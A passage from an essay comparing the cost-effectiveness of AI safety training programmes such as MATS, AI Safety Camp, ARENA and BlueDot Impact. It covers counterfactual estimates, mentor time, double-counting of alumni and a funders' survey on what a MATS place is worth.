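| Camp: 5% are counterfactual and stay 2 years | 0.10 | $10,100 |
| Camp: 10% are counterfactual and stay 5 years | 0.50 | $2,020 |
| MATS: 20% are counterfactual and stay 5 years | 1.00 | $40,800 |
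| MATS: the same, and another 60% start six months sooner | 1.30 | $31,400 |
| MATS: 50% are counterfactual and stay 10 years | 5.00 | $8,160 |

If the fourth row is accurate for MATS and the second for the camp, a year of research by a MATS alumnus has to be worth about 16 times as much as one by a camp alumnus for MATS to be as cost-effective. With the camp's weaker result in the first row, the figure falls to three times. In the most favourable case for MATS and the least favourable for the camp, MATS is cheaper even if the research is equally good.

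The assumption that 60% of participants are accelerated by six months may be generous. In the survey that Kidd quoted, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. But acceleration has little effect on the result. It adds 0.3 years per participant, while raising the counterfactual share from 20% to 50%, at five years each, would add 1.5 years.

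Research careers vary so much in impact that a ratio of 16 may be plausible. A member of the MATS team found it plausible that the top one to five participants in a cohort account for most of its impact. In a cohort of 60 at $35,000 each, that would be at least $420,000 for each of those top participants. If one of them does work that nobody else would have done for years, the cohort's average impact could easily justify its cost. The camp also has outstanding alumni, and one or two in several hundred would greatly raise its average too.

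### Reach, selection and mentors

The best argument for the cheaper formats is that they find people fellowships miss. Linsefors has argued that anyone who wants to fund only programmes like MATS must believe both that only the top applicants matter and that selection never rejects someone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first claim but thought the second was absurd. Some camp participants later get into MATS, so either its selectors had overlooked them or they improved at the camp, and either explanation counts in the camp's favour.

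One donor gave the camp €5,000 two years after attending it, and said there was a good chance he would never have become a researcher without it. MATS could not have replaced the camp for him. He now works at Apollo Research, where he thought four of the six people on his team had attended the camp. He is not a typical participant, but his account is more specific than most survey answers about what would have happened without the camp.

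Cheaper formats also reach people who live far from Berkeley and London. For its second round of 2026, TARA invited applications from 12 cities between Delhi and Auckland. Its organisers think the format could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. MATS can't grow that quickly, since every participant needs a mentor.

Mentors' time may matter more than money. MATS uses 30 mentor hours per participant, which comes to about 150 hours per counterfactual researcher if 20% of participants are counterfactual researchers, and about 44 if 68% are. The camp uses almost no mentor time. If the field lacks experienced mentors, the camp has an advantage beyond its low budget.

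The case for expensive programmes starts from the same shortage of good mentors. MATS responds to it by trying to pair mentors only with people who will make the most of their time. Kidd describes the mentors as its main client and says they want to work only with the best. He also argues that the strongest participants would take a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, if they had one. Their attendance shows that MATS was their best option at the time, but not how much better it was than the next one.

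Critics have questioned the quality of the camp's projects. One counted only two papers from 2022 or later on a list of its publications, and thought a better measure would be the value of the research its alumni go on to produce. Another reader replied that the list had only eight papers, so it was weak evidence about recent editions. Linsefors agreed that the alumni's later research was worth counting, because most of the camp's value comes from training.

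When Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, he thought its research leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. Only a small fraction of the teams excited him, so he recommended against a grant, although he was happy with the fund's earlier grants. The cost estimate relies on Arb Research's survey of people from past editions, and their success rate may not carry over if the camp now has weaker leads and far more participants.

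### When several programmes claim one researcher

Hobbhahn attended both AI Safety Camp and MATS. MATS quotes him in its appeals as proof of its impact, while Linsefors pointed to his list of publications when a critic asked what camp alumni had produced. Both programmes may well have helped him, but adding up their results counts him twice.

Many participants probably attend more than one programme. ARENA has advertised that its alumni become MATS scholars and LASR Labs participants, and TARA counts a fellowship place as a success. People also move in the other direction. Of the 26 who finished ARENA's eighth round, eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, and some had just completed another programme.

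In the next example, the same 100 people take BlueDot Impact's technical course, the camp, ARENA and MATS. Thirty of them become researchers but would not have done so without any training, and each programme claims credit for all 30.

| Programme | Spending on 100 people | Cost per researcher claimed |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | $71,000 | $2,400 |
| AI Safety Camp | $101,000 | $3,400 |
| ARENA | $1,235,000 | $41,200 |
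| MATS | $4,080,000 | $136,000 |
| All four | $5,487,000 | $182,900 |

The four programmes together claim 120 researchers, but they are all counting the same 30, each of whom cost $182,900 to train across the four. BlueDot Impact's figure of $2,400 per researcher would be the right one for a donor only if all 30 would have given up without its course and the other three programmes had carried on unchanged. If 27 of them would have found another way in, the course added three researchers at about $23,700 each.

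This kind of counting favours cheap early programmes most, because they can claim careers that later programmes paid for. BlueDot Impact's £7,500 and the camp's $12,000 to $30,000 both leave out whatever other donors spent on the same people afterwards. MATS benefits too, since its participants often arrive with skills and motivation that someone else paid to develop.

### What funders think a MATS place is worth

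An informal survey from around 2024 gives some idea of what funders would pay. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI safety, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of different achievements. He received 61 responses and excluded 11, mostly from people who had failed a question checking that they understood the task. His unit of value was one extra technical researcher of typical quality graduating from a programme like MATS.

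Respondents also said how many such researchers would be as valuable as $1 million given to a good grantmaker. The median answer works out to $125,000 per researcher, which the blogger rounded to $100,000. He warned that individual answers varied widely.

Someone from MATS replied that $100,000 was four or five times the actual cost of adding a participant, which fits the quotes of $22,400 and $24,400 from that period. That sum is only about two and a half times the 2026 price of $40,800. If the respondents had in mind someone who would not otherwise be a researcher, a place is worth its price when that is true of at least 41% of participants. Including the average extension stipend raises the share to between 63% and 86%.

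Another commenter pointed out that the extra participant is probably weaker than the typical one in the survey question, and that other people have already paid for much of that participant's earlier training. The MATS commenter thought the extra participant would be only slightly weaker, because mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same applicants, so an extra place often allows another mentor to take part. The survey's wording left it unclear whether "creating" a researcher included the earlier training.

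Some other results are hard to believe. The answers implied that a five-percentile improvement in American AI policy was worth only about $8.1 million. One reader thought the respondents had badly overrated technical researchers compared with government. If that reader is right, a MATS graduate is worth less than $100,000 relative to other things a donor could fund.

The same $100,000 would justify a $1,010 place at the camp if one participant in 100 became a researcher as good as a typical MATS graduate. If the camp's researchers were worth a tenth as much, one participant in ten would have to become a researcher, which is the upper end of the camp's own estimate.
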